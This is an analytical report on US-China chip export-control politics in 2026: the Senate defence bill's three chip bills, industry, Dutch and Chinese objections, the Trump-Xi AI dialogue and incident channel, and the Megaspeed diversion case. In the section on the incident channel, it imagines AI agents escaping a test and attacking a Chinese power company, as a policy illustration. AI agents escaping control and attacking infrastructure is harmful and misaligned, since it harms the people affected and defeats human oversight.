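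The Senate also had little time to take up the bill. The two chambers were not in Washington together between 23 July and 14 September, according to ABC News' *Military funding, AI and more* (2026). By 29 September the Senate was preparing to leave at the end of the week, according to Political Wire's *Senate GOP Leaves Trump's Defense Boost in Limbo* (2026). That left less than three weeks for the Senate to act before the campaign for the 3 November elections. The full Senate had still not passed a version by mid-October, so Cooper and Burke compared the House's bill with the Senate committee's version in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026).

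Schumer was therefore demanding votes on measures in a bill that his own party had refused to debate. Democrats could reply that they had blocked it over a war, and that Republican leaders could have scheduled separate votes on the chip bills at any time. Those leaders had reasons not to, since in mid-July the administration had yet to take a public position on the bills and most of the technology industry was lobbying against them. A separate vote during the summit would also have made Republican senators choose between the bills and a president who was hosting Xi.

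Even a Senate vote might not have been enough, since the GAIN AI Act had passed the Senate the year before but was left out of the final defence bill.

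## Why did most of the industry and some foreign governments oppose the bills?

Most of the companies that opposed the bills sold chips, machines or computing power abroad and feared losing foreign customers. The Dutch government wanted to protect ASML's sales and objected to American officials deciding what a Dutch company may export. The AI developer Anthropic was the notable exception in the industry and supported all three bills in the Senate's defence package.

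### The letter of 3 September

On 3 September 2026 several industry groups sent a joint letter asking the Senate and House Armed Services Committees to take the Chip Security Act, the MATCH Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act out of the defence bill. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association with 80 member companies, led the effort. Roll Call listed Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google among ITI's members. ITI said its membership was "aligned" against the bills, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). But a joint letter doesn't show how much each member cares, so it is weak evidence of what OpenAI or Google would have said separately.

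ITI's senior vice president, Mike Flynn, had explained its reasoning to the Senate Banking Committee in June. In *Written Testimony of Mike Flynn* (2026), he argued that Congress should not "play BIS's role" by fixing technical limits in law for years, because nobody can predict how the technology will develop. The September letter made a similar argument against the AI OVERWATCH Act, calling its 18-month period "an eternity". Axios described this as a review period for licences, but a report republished by Senator Banks's office (2026) described it as a ban, already shortened from two years, on sales of the most advanced chips, such as Nvidia's Blackwells.

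A chip that was Nvidia's best at the start of the eighteen-month ban could be a generation behind by the end. But an expiry date also limits the harm from a badly chosen threshold. The bills' supporters wanted rules that officials couldn't quickly undo, and the H20 is evidence for their case, because the administration had stopped sales of that chip and allowed them again within months. Flynn told the senators that companies need "clarity and certainty", but leaving the details to BIS had given them little of either.

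Flynn proposed strengthening BIS instead. ITI supported a $215 million (90%) increase in the agency's budget and several bills to improve licensing and enforcement. More staff would probably help BIS catch smugglers and process applications faster. They would not help where officials had chosen not to act, as when the Commerce Department reportedly held back more than 100 Entity List additions to avoid angering Beijing.

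### Would foreign buyers stop trusting American chips?

The associations objected to the Chip Security Act mainly because they thought foreign customers would see location checks as American government control. They wrote that "merely creating the impression" of deeper control would be harmful. Flynn had told the Senate that foreigners already worried about the security and reliability of American technology, though he called those worries "unfounded". In an article, *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, he predicted that the bill would push countries that should be core customers towards suppliers elsewhere.

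This argument can be right even if the checks are harmless, because a German hospital, for example, might avoid American chips in the mistaken belief that Washington could switch them off. Flynn said that fears of an American "kill switch" had prompted a European Union proposal to assess whether Europe relies too much on foreign cloud services. The US Chamber of Commerce was also worried about Europe. *Europe's Tech Sovereignty Gamble* (Heiber, Torres and Bradley, 2026) warned that a European Commission proposal known as CADA could sideline American cloud and AI companies.

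These examples show that distrust can threaten sales, but they are little evidence of how the Chip Security Act would affect them. European officials drafted their plans while the bill was still a proposal, and Flynn's example concerned cloud services, where an American company keeps running the system after the sale. A buyer that installs a chip in its own building depends less on the seller, though a chip that regularly reports to an outside server would narrow that difference.

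Nvidia had weakened the industry's case by developing a similar feature. NBC News reported that in December 2025 the company announced technology that could meet some of the bill's requirements. Flynn accepted that companies sometimes have good commercial reasons to verify where their chips are, but objected to the government requiring it. The difference matters because customers can decline an optional feature, but it is fairly narrow, since foreign buyers of advanced chips already have to follow American rules on resale.

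Congress could reduce the distrust without dropping the bill, for example by adopting the House version's alternatives to electronic checks and its clause on kill switches.

The industry also questioned whether the checks would work. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia and AMD, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic representative from Illinois, said Nvidia's own staff had told him the checks were feasible. He recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarised an MIT Technology Review interview.

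Foster co-sponsored the bill and said Nvidia never put this in writing, and the company did not respond to the magazine's questions. But his account fits Nvidia's December announcement. Some location-verification companies also supported the bill, including GeoComply, which helps streaming and betting services such as Amazon Prime Video and FanDuel block users outside permitted areas. GeoComply might win business from a tracking requirement, so its support isn't neutral evidence either. On balance, basic location checks look feasible, but this evidence doesn't show how much they would cost or how well they would resist a skilled attacker.

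### Would rivals gain?

The letter warned that the bills would hurt America's dominance of global markets. Flynn had described how this could happen. American chip companies made about three-quarters of their 2023 sales abroad, and they spend much of that revenue on research. If Washington blocks a sale, a foreign competitor can take the customer and the money, which Flynn called "backfilling". Oxman (2026) cited a news report in April testimony to the House for ITI that Huawei was looking for AI chip customers in the Middle East and Southeast Asia.

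The three-quarters figure is a poor measure of what the bills put at risk. It covers all chips and all foreign countries, whereas the AI OVERWATCH Act restricts sales of powerful AI chips to China and a few other adversaries. Nvidia's data-centre business was also growing very fast with hardly any licensed sales to China.

Huawei's search for customers is more relevant, but it doesn't show that the company had chips to sell them. Chinese AI companies were short of computing power in 2026, so customers at home might have bought any chips Huawei sent to the Gulf. The industry's warning would become more serious if Chinese factories expanded enough to supply both markets.

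The MATCH Act aims to prevent that expansion by keeping advanced tools out of Chinese factories. FDD Action's *Request for Inclusion of AI Export Control Provisions in the FY2027 NDAA* (2026), a letter to congressional leaders, asked for five provisions that would together "close critical gaps". In a letter first shared with Semafor, another group of supporters called it "dangerous and shortsighted" to let adversaries have the chips and tools they need to challenge American dominance.

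ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October that restricting tools would only make Chinese companies build their own machines faster, according to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026). But in ITI's own testimony, Flynn said China was using lithography machines bought legally from American allies to make AI chips and to help develop extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, the most advanced kind. So selling machines to China can also help it replace them. The controls of 2022 had already given Beijing a strong reason to develop its own tools, so further limits would probably add less motivation than Dassen suggested, while making the work harder.

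### Would diplomacy suffer?

The associations said the Chip Security Act would damage American diplomacy by "reinforcing the perception that U.S. products and services cannot be trusted". They also objected to the MATCH Act on diplomatic grounds, although ITI shared much of its aim. In June, Flynn had complained that companies in allied countries could sell tools to Chinese firms on the Entity List, and said ITI looked forward to working on joint controls. He wanted allies to agree to the controls, while the bill would impose American ones if allies refused.

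Supporters thought persuasion alone had left too many gaps. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Strengthening the U.S. Export Control Regime*, a letter backing the bills, said the MATCH Act would close loopholes "by requiring alignment" between American and allied controls. It added that the Senate package contained a stronger version of the act than the House committee had approved.

Evidence supports both positions. The Netherlands restricted exports of some DUV machines in 2023 without an American law forcing it to, but Chinese chipmakers could still buy others. A deadline might persuade the Dutch to go further, but it could also make them less willing to help with the next problem. By late November, their trade minister was discussing possible countermeasures. The diplomatic argument was the industry's best-supported one, at least against the MATCH Act.

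### Why companies had different interests

The letter presented one industry view, but the bills would affect its members in very different ways.

| Part of the industry | What it could lose | What it could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designers, such as Nvidia and AMD | Sales to China, and the cost of location checks | Weaker Chinese competitors, if the MATCH Act works |
| American toolmakers, such as Applied Materials | More of their Chinese sales | Similar limits on their foreign rivals |
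| Cloud companies | Time and money spent proving where their chips are | Licence-free shipments to many of their own foreign data centres, under the AI OVERWATCH Act as introduced |
| AI developers | Foreign customers, if distrust of American technology spreads | Chinese rivals with less computing power |

Some companies belong in more than one row. Google, for example, designs AI chips, rents out computing power and develops its own models. A company that dislikes only one of the bills might also join its partners in opposing all three, because it may need their help on another issue later.

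AI developers had the most obvious reason to support the bills. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had complained about distillation, and a shortage of chips would make it less useful to Chinese laboratories. Developers would also face less competition for Nvidia's limited supply if fewer chips went to China. However, they depend on chip designers and cloud companies, so they have a reason not to oppose them in public.

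### Why Anthropic left the association

Anthropic supported all three bills and decided to leave ITI because the association was trying to stop them, Axios reported on 8 September. ITI confirmed that Anthropic had left over ITI's position on the bills, which the association called a "broad consensus". According to Axios, supporters argued that the bills would make existing controls more durable and keep the best American chips and chipmaking tools away from China's military and AI laboratories.

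Anthropic has a commercial interest in the tighter controls it supports on security grounds, because they would slow the Chinese laboratories it had accused of copying Claude. It had also disagreed with OpenAI and Google over AI safety legislation, and was the only major company that did not directly sign a letter supporting open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. A critic could say Anthropic wanted the government to restrain rivals that give their models away. That might be part of its motivation, but it does not affect whether more chips would strengthen China's military.

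Anthropic also had allies outside the industry, including the conservative groups Heritage Action and American Compass, which Axios named among the bills' supporters. Their support made it hard for senators to dismiss the bills as a Democratic attack on Trump or one company's attempt to handicap its competitors.

### Nvidia's lobbying

Nvidia had the most to lose from the AI OVERWATCH Act, and it lobbied directly rather than relying on trade associations. Its general counsel, Tim Teter, led the campaign to sell more chips to China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (2026). Sources told CBS that he spoke several times a day with government officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Jensen Huang later supported stricter controls, but his company still opposed them in September.

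CBS News put the cost of Nvidia's lobbying effort at $10.5 million. *NVIDIA's China Chip Lobbying, Checked Against the Public Filings* (Pritchard, 2026) compared that figure with the company's disclosures and found that not everything added up, so it is safer to treat the figure as approximate. Nvidia's reports list chip bills, which confirms that it lobbied on the legislation. But federal lobbying reports don't divide a company's spending by bill, so nobody outside Nvidia can tell how much went towards stopping these three.

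Other AI companies were also spending more on lobbying. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) described a spike in the third quarter of 2026, when the industry faced criticism from both parties and the prospect of more regulation. Companies were also lobbying on many other issues, including AI safety, so the rise can't be attributed to export controls alone.

Ten million dollars is very little for Nvidia, which earned about that much from data-centre products every 15 minutes in the quarter to July. Access to officials was probably worth more than the money. Semafor reported that the White House also opposed the bills, but Axios said that they had entered the Senate package after "White House technical assistance". Both reports could be true, because officials often help correct the drafting of bills they oppose.

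The broader business lobby had other concerns about the defence bill. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), sent to the Armed Services Committees in October, began its list of requested changes with the limits on contractors' share buybacks and dividends.

### The Dutch objection

Dutch ministers began lobbying against the MATCH Act soon after senators introduced it in April. Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the foreign trade minister, went to Washington in June and said export controls work best "when countries cooperate out of conviction", according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). He called ASML part of "the core of our economy" and said its exports were a matter for the Netherlands to decide.

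ASML earned €27 billion in China over three years from selling and maintaining machines, or between 26% and 36% of its revenue. It expected China's share to fall to about 20% in 2026, according to *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026), but its total sales had grown so much that its revenue from China may hardly have changed. A fifth of its third-quarter sales of €11.7 billion is about €2.3 billion. At that rate, ASML would earn a little more than €9 billion a year in China, about the same as its average over the previous three years.

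Sjoerdsma told the Dutch parliament on 26 November that the bill went "far, far too far" and could leave ASML unable to do business in China at all. That is the worst case, because the Senate bill exempts foreign-owned factories such as Samsung's. But ASML would still lose business with China's leading chipmakers, including the income from servicing machines it had already sold them.

Apart from any losses to ASML, the Dutch government objected that the bill would let an American official forbid a sale by a Dutch company even after a Dutch official had approved it. The foreign ministry called such measures "unacceptable between partners". American officials had less confidence in Dutch enforcement. In June Lutnick said that one of ASML's most sophisticated machines had reached China, which ASML denied.

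The Netherlands planned to ask Washington not to enforce the bill if it became law. It would also work with the European Union to limit the damage and consider countermeasures, according to a Reuters report quoted in *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Sjoerdsma was already working with the European Commission, Germany and France to stop the bill.

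The campaign grew in early December, when Dutch members of parliament warned Congress that the bill could undermine the technological advantage it was meant to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the proposal "extremely unwise" alongside French President Emmanuel Macron in Paris. The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026) reported that he announced his own appeal to Congress on 4 December.

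### The Chinese objection

China objected as soon as the three bills joined the Senate package in July. Liu Chang, a spokesperson for its embassy in Washington, said that "arbitrary disruption and damage" to global supply chains served nobody's interest, Chow reported. He said markets and companies had built those supply chains, and told the United States to stop "politicising, weaponising and ideologising" trade and technology. In another statement, the Chinese government warned that these and similar measures would disrupt "the stability of the global semiconductor industrial and supply chains".

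The MATCH Act is meant to stop certain Chinese factories from getting tools and repairs, so it would certainly disrupt part of the supply chain. The damage might spread further than intended, because SMIC and Hua Hong also make ordinary chips for cars and household appliances. Foreign manufacturers that buy those chips could face shortages if machines broke down and nobody could legally fix them.

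The Chip Security Act's location checks, by contrast, would hardly affect lawful trade with China. They would mainly threaten a supply chain run by smugglers.

Beijing had also used supply chains as a weapon itself, most clearly with its rare-earth controls of October 2025. Chinese officials were keeping out most of the H200s that Washington had licensed, so they were not leaving the chip trade to what Liu called "the law of the market".

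## What did Trump and Xi agree about AI and chips?

Trump and Xi agreed to hold more talks on the risks and benefits of AI, to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, and to extend their trade truce by two months. Neither government announced any change to the American rules on AI chips. But the truce also covered the affiliates rule, so the extension affected export controls.

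### What each side wanted

China wanted looser American technology controls, but buying more H200s was hardly urgent because its government was rejecting most of them. China had more to gain from keeping the affiliates rule suspended and stopping the three bills in the Senate's defence package. Asia Times (2026) reported in July that Chinese state media and commentators expected Washington to tighten its controls further, which they thought would only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency.

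The same commentators said the Trump administration had asked for AI talks because it feared China was getting ahead, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had given a different reason in May, saying the talks should aim to keep powerful AI models from spreading to non-state actors, according to Quartz (2026). Criminals or terrorists with such models could threaten both countries.

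By September Bessent was concentrating on the incident channel, which he discussed with Chinese officials the weekend before the summit (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Washington also wanted China to buy more American goods and improve the supply of rare earths. *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026) reported that on the day Xi arrived, Bessent said China was keeping its promise to buy 25 million tonnes of soybeans but falling short on a separate promise about other farm products.

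China wanted the AI talks to be technical rather than political, according to Quartz. Specialists comparing ways to test a model could avoid American accusations about distillation, but they would also be poorly placed to complain about chip controls. China's preference therefore suggests that it did not see the AI talks as its main chance to get the controls relaxed.

### What the Beijing summit in May had settled

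Much of what the leaders announced in September began at their Beijing summit in May. There, China promised to buy $17 billion of American farm products a year through 2028 and approved an initial purchase of 200 Boeing aircraft. The two governments also created a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment, according to the Georgian news site Commersant. The Board of Trade deals with "non-sensitive goods", which presumably exclude advanced AI chips. The Board of Investment is a forum for discussing investment between the two countries.

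The leaders also agreed in May that their governments would hold talks on AI. Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun confirmed this on 19 May, according to *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said chip controls had not been a major topic, and Trump gave two conflicting accounts of whether they had come up.

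Bessent had said the AI talks could begin within four to eight weeks, which would have meant mid-July at the latest. But in late July the two governments had still not decided who would attend, where they would meet or what they would discuss. China expected to need another month just to choose which ministries to send.

The first session of the AI dialogue took place shortly before Xi's visit, as part of the eighth round of US-China trade talks. China's Commerce Ministry announced it on 24 September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). So the officials bargaining over tariffs and minerals were also closely involved in the AI talks.

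### What the two governments announced in September

The White House published its account of the results late on 25 September in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China published a shorter list the next day, which appears in full in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The two accounts agree on most of the main points, but the governments described them differently.

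| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| AI talks | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange by November | An "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange in November |
| AI incidents | A communication channel between the two governments | The same |
| Board of Trade | Began operating during the week of the summit | The two sides will establish it and take it forward |
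| Investment | Board of Investment created in May | An investment council discussed in the trade talks; only "other mechanisms" in the summit list |
| Tariffs | Further work on cuts covering about $30 billion of goods | An arrangement for reciprocal cuts covering $30 billion of goods |
| Trade truce | Extended to 10 January 2027, as Bessent announced | Extended, with no date in the summit list |
| Coal | China will import at least 10 million tonnes in 2027 and 2028 | Not in the summit list |
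| Rare earths | Continued work on American concerns about supply | Not in the summit list |

The tariff cuts mostly cover uncontroversial goods such as farm products and holiday decorations, according to *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune. The two governments also planned an agreement on how their armed forces would communicate during a crisis.

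The Kuala Lumpur outcomes that China listed as extended are the same trade truce that Americans associate with Busan. American and Chinese negotiators worked out the terms in Kuala Lumpur in October 2025, shortly before Trump and Xi approved them in Busan.

### What only one side reported

The White House wrote that China had agreed to buy coal, but Xinhua's list of results did not include any purchases. Beijing may have made the promise but preferred not to advertise concessions, especially purchases that Trump could present at home as a victory. Still, a promise that appears only in the American account is easier for China to reinterpret later.

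The wording on rare earths was weaker than in May, when the White House said that China would address American concerns about shortages. In September it said the two sides were still working on them, with the goal of getting shipments back to "appropriate levels", but it gave no quantity or deadline. The White House had evidently not got what it wanted in the four months between the summits.

The two governments used different names for AI. According to Berkowitz, the White House said both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", or SI. Trump had introduced the term because he disliked the word AI (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). China's own account used "AI" throughout. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for machines far more capable than people, but the White House was using it for AI in general, so the name does not limit the dialogue to such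 machines.

China's list included two subjects of lesser practical importance, the arrival of two giant pandas at Zoo Atlanta and the countries' alliance in the Second World War. It did not include Taiwan or the American accusations about distillation.

### Did the leaders discuss chip controls?

The published accounts do not show whether Trump and Xi agreed on anything about chips. Xinhua's list does not mention chips, and neither do the Axios and Associated Press reports on the White House fact sheet. He Yadong, a spokesperson for China's Commerce Ministry, named several subjects of the trade talks before the summit, including tariff cuts, the two boards and the truce. Chip controls were not among them, but he presented these subjects as examples rather than a complete list.

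Governments use these summaries mainly to publish what they have agreed. If Xi had asked for B200 chips and Trump had refused, neither side would have had much reason to mention it. Similarly, the two sides announced no agreement on chips from the May summit, but Trump eventually said the subject had come up there.

China also had reasons not to ask for Nvidia's best chips. By September it was presenting its AI industry as self-reliant, and a public request would have undermined that image. It could also get some advanced computing power by renting chips abroad.

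Bessent's reported remarks around the visit were about trade and the AI dialogue. Trump said he was reluctant to add new AI guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That helps explain why the AI agreement was modest, but it doesn't show what he told Xi about chips. Greer's comment after the May summit is more direct, but he made it four months before the September meeting, so it isn't evidence of what was said there.

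If Xi asked for a general loosening of chip controls, he did not get a lasting promise. The Commerce Department tightened its chip rules in November.

### How the truce kept the affiliates rule suspended

Bessent announced a 61-day extension of the truce after meeting Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng. Bessent said the two sides were exploring whether they could "do a bigger deal as opposed to just a series of smaller things", but he did not promise to finish one by January. China welcomed the extension and said it would create a stable environment for economic cooperation, according to The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026).

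The leaders' agreement did not by itself change American regulations, so the affiliates rule would still have returned in November if the Bureau of Industry and Security had not separately extended its suspension. The bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) took effect on 9 November and runs through 10 January 2027, the same end date as the truce. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) also treated the extension as part of the truce.

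The extension mainly helped unlisted Chinese subsidiaries of blacklisted firms keep buying ordinary components or less tightly controlled equipment. It did little for subsidiaries trying to get B200s, because the advanced-chip controls cover buyers in China regardless of who owns those companies.

China took a matching step on minerals. On 24 November, its Commerce Ministry extended the suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States. The suspension was due to end three days later and now runs until 27 January, according to *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026), a Xinhua report. The ministry also kept suspended its stricter checks on who buys Chinese graphite and what they use it for.

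These minerals were already part of the chip dispute. China announced the ban in December 2024, a day after the Biden administration tightened its chip controls. Gallium and germanium are used in some semiconductors.

China's suspension lasts 17 days longer than America's. If BIS let the affiliates rule return in January, Beijing could wait to see how strictly BIS enforced it before deciding whether to block the minerals again. Beijing could also end its suspension early, so the extra time does not guarantee American companies a supply.

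Both the original suspension and its extension support Schumer's complaint about bargaining. But BIS and its Chinese counterpart can reverse these steps fairly easily, so the two sides seem to keep postponing a threat more than making a permanent concession.

### How the AI dialogue and incident channel would work

The AI dialogue lets officials discuss dangers in advance, while the incident channel is for warning the other government after something has gone wrong.

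In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". For example, they could compare ways of checking whether a model helps people make biological weapons. They could share a testing method without sharing the model, although a test can reveal which dangerous abilities its designers worry about.

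Bessent also wanted human judgement to stay "firmly in command" of the technology. Xi had similarly said in Washington that AI should remain under human control, according to The Korea Times' *Xi says US, China reach new trade arrangement during summit with Trump* (2026). The two agree on this principle, but it is too vague to settle, for instance, whether a person must approve each action of an AI system or only be able to shut it down.

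The incident channel is more specific, and some people have compared it to the Cold War "red telephone". Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after slow communication had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. If an American company's AI agents escaped from a test and attacked a Chinese power company, Chinese officials might think the US government had ordered the attack. A prompt warning through the channel could stop them from retaliating.

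But Berkowitz noted that it was unclear what kind of incident would require a warning or what each side would tell the other. The two governments also have not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

In the example, the American company would probably learn of the escape before the government did, and it might not yet know how far the agents had spread. If officials waited for a full investigation, they could warn China too late, but if they reported every suspicious event, they might reveal weaknesses in American systems and swamp China with false alarms. China would face the same choice with its own companies, and neither government could easily tell whether the other was withholding information.

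### Did the dialogue meet by November?

It is unclear whether the promised exchange took place. The White House had said it would happen "by November", and China had said "in November". Bessent said on 10 November that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue, and EconoTimes still described the talks as due on 17 November.

When Xi and Trump met two days later, Xi called for more communication on AI's security risks, and Trump listed "super intelligence" among the areas for cooperation, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Xinhua did not report a session of the dialogue, but officials could have held one without announcing it, so they may still have met the deadline. A few remarks between the leaders would be a poor substitute, though, for the detailed exchange on testing that Bessent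 had described.

Trade talks moved faster. The Board of Trade held its first meeting by video on 13 November, and the governments were planning a meeting on agriculture, according to Ng (2026) in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

### Should Washington link chip controls to AI safety?

Some analysts want the United States to keep its chip export controls so that China has a reason to take AI safety talks seriously. Others think the controls make such talks less likely to succeed.

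One argument for pressure is that if China needs American chips, Washington can offer them in return for safety commitments, and would be foolish to supply them before getting those commitments. Another is that a shortage of computing power could slow Chinese laboratories, which might make American companies more willing to spend time testing their own models. On this view, selling China more chips would make the race closer and leave both sides less room for caution.

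But Washington can only bargain with export controls if it is willing to relax them when China does what it asks. Many supporters of the controls want to keep the B200 away from China's military and AI laboratories whatever Beijing promises about safety, and the AI OVERWATCH Act as introduced would have prohibited those sales. A control that Washington will never lift may slow China down, but it gives Chinese negotiators no reason to make concessions.

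Opponents of pressure argue that Chinese officials will not discuss their most advanced models openly with a government that is trying to hold their companies back. Those officials might suspect that a question about safety testing was an attempt to find out how far China had got, and the suspicion would have some basis. According to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, former American officials argued in July that safety talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. The chance to gain that insight is a good reason for Washington to attend, but it also gives Beijing a reason to say little.

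Earlier talks provide some evidence for both views. When American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, the Chinese side protested against American restrictions, and there was no second round under Biden. Two months later China suspended nuclear arms-control talks over American weapons sales to Taiwan, so it has been willing to punish Washington in one area for its actions in another. But in November 2024, when the chip controls had been in force for two years, Biden and Xi still agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

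The events of September 2026 also suggest that the two countries can hold talks while Washington applies pressure. American agencies publicly accused six Chinese AI companies of distillation on 8 September, and Chinese officials still attended the first session of the new dialogue later that month. The B200 was off limits to China throughout. However, agreeing to meet is much easier than sharing useful information about a dangerous model, and nobody has shown that the new dialogue can get the two sides to share it.

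A third option is to keep chip export controls separate from cooperation on AI incidents. The United States and its allies restricted computer sales to the Soviet Union for most of the Cold War, but Washington still set up the hotline and signed arms-control treaties with Moscow. Each side had its own reasons to avoid an accidental war, so neither needed concessions in return for cooperating. An AI incident channel should work similarly, because China would benefit from a warning about escaped American AI agents even if it never received another Nvidia chip.

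A more ambitious agreement would make it harder to keep AI talks separate from chip controls. If the two countries wanted to limit the training of very powerful models, for example, they would need some way to check how many advanced chips each side had and how it was using them, and chip controls would then be hard to exclude from the talks. Holding the first AI session within the trade talks could also make separation harder, since either side could delay the next session to get its way on tariffs or minerals. For the modest steps announced in September, though, the case for keeping the subjects apart is stronger than the case for trading one for the other.

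### How experts judged the summit

The Associated Press reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that some experts still considered the steps towards cooperation important. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, thought the emphasis on military dialogue, crisis management and regular work between officials could make stability "more durable and institutionalized". If he is right, the new arrangements matter more than the few concrete results, because they could keep working if the two leaders stop getting along.

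Analysts were harsher after Trump and Xi met again in November. They said Trump had gained little from three summits in 2026 while Xi had strengthened his position in the world, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). The September results partly support this. Trump got a promise on coal and some cooperation against fentanyl but did not solve his rare-earths problem. Xi got a grand state visit and two more months without the affiliates rule.

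George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told Ng in November that both sides might want to start with something relatively easy, such as farm trade, to show results and build trust before tackling AI and chip controls. That is a sensible way to begin a negotiation, but trust built through farm trade may not help much in talks about Nvidia's best chips. Six days after the Board of Trade's first meeting, Trump credited it with bringing "greater balance" to trade with China.

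## Why did the Commerce Department tighten the chip rules in November 2026?

The Commerce Department tightened its rules because the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's foreign-policy staff, pushed it to. On 16 November the department's export-control bureau, BIS, released a rule that restricts renting American AI chips abroad to Chinese companies. Officials had been arguing about chip diversion for months before a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a Singapore company called Megaspeed made the argument public.

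### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed International sells computing power from Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres, and Chinese companies are among its customers. Many of the chips it imported are reportedly missing from its data centres, and American officials suspect that it diverted some to China. Catalini and Rugaber report in *Nvidia scandal sparks Trump Cabinet split* that the company said in December 2025 there was "no evidence" of such exports.

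BIS began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, according to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments that Tang reported. In May 2025 BIS asked Nvidia for records of sales to Megaspeed. The next month Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. Commerce agents and Singapore law enforcement also inspected Megaspeed's sites and interviewed Alice Huang, the Chinese businesswoman who used to lead it. The Justice Department then took charge of the criminal investigation, which was still open in mid-November 2026.

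Estimates of Megaspeed's business with Nvidia vary. Catalini and Rugaber put its reported purchases at more than $4 billion. In *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, Johnson (2026) cited reports that Alice Huang had helped arrange $12 billion of deals. Both figures could be right if Nvidia never delivered some of what the deals covered.

Singapore and Malaysia were also looking into the shipments. Singapore confirmed in November that it had investigated Megaspeed over "potential false declarations" about servers sent through Singapore to Malaysia and possibly on to somewhere else. Malaysia was checking whether imported chips had left the country, and its trade ministry said it would not let itself "be used to get around export controls".

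According to Axios, the New York Times reported on 10 November that BIS head Jeffrey Kessler had abruptly stopped an investigation into Megaspeed after Nvidia intervened. A person familiar with the investigation told the Associated Press that Nvidia had not intervened. The joint statement gives a more ordinary explanation, that BIS handed a criminal case to prosecutors. But that does not explain why the Commerce Department left Megaspeed off the Entity List, since it can list a company without waiting for a conviction.

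### Huang's resignation and return

In May 2026 Trump and other officials received a highly classified memo about Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang, whom US intelligence suspected of being a Chinese agent, Axios reported. China has denied the spying allegations. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was among those who got the memo before Trump's trip to China that month, which Jensen Huang joined anyway.

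The relationship became public in November. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that Huang resigned after admitting an affair with Alice Huang. The affair matters to export controls because it would mean the head of Nvidia had an undisclosed tie to a customer that the government suspected of diverting Nvidia's chips. It does not show that he knew of any diversion or helped with it. Trump defended him, saying Huang had told him he had "absolutely no idea" that she was a spy.

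News reports give Huang different titles because his position changed twice in eleven days. He resigned on 12 November, according to GadgetBond's *Jensen Huang returns as NVIDIA CEO after 11 days* (2026), so articles from the following week call him Nvidia's former chief executive. On 23 November, Nvidia announced his immediate return as president, chief executive and board member.

Nvidia's board had not previously intended to bring Jensen Huang back, according to *NVIDIA reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO and president, effective immediately* (Holt, 2026). *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the board voted unanimously to reinstate him and said that input from the US government had left it confident he posed no national security risk. Nvidia's shares rose by roughly 30% when the market opened. But an investigation was still under way when Huang returned, according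 to *Jensen Huang 'honoured to return' to Nvidia* (Combs, 2026), and the board's assurance about him does not settle whether Megaspeed sent chips to China.

### The dispute in Trump's cabinet

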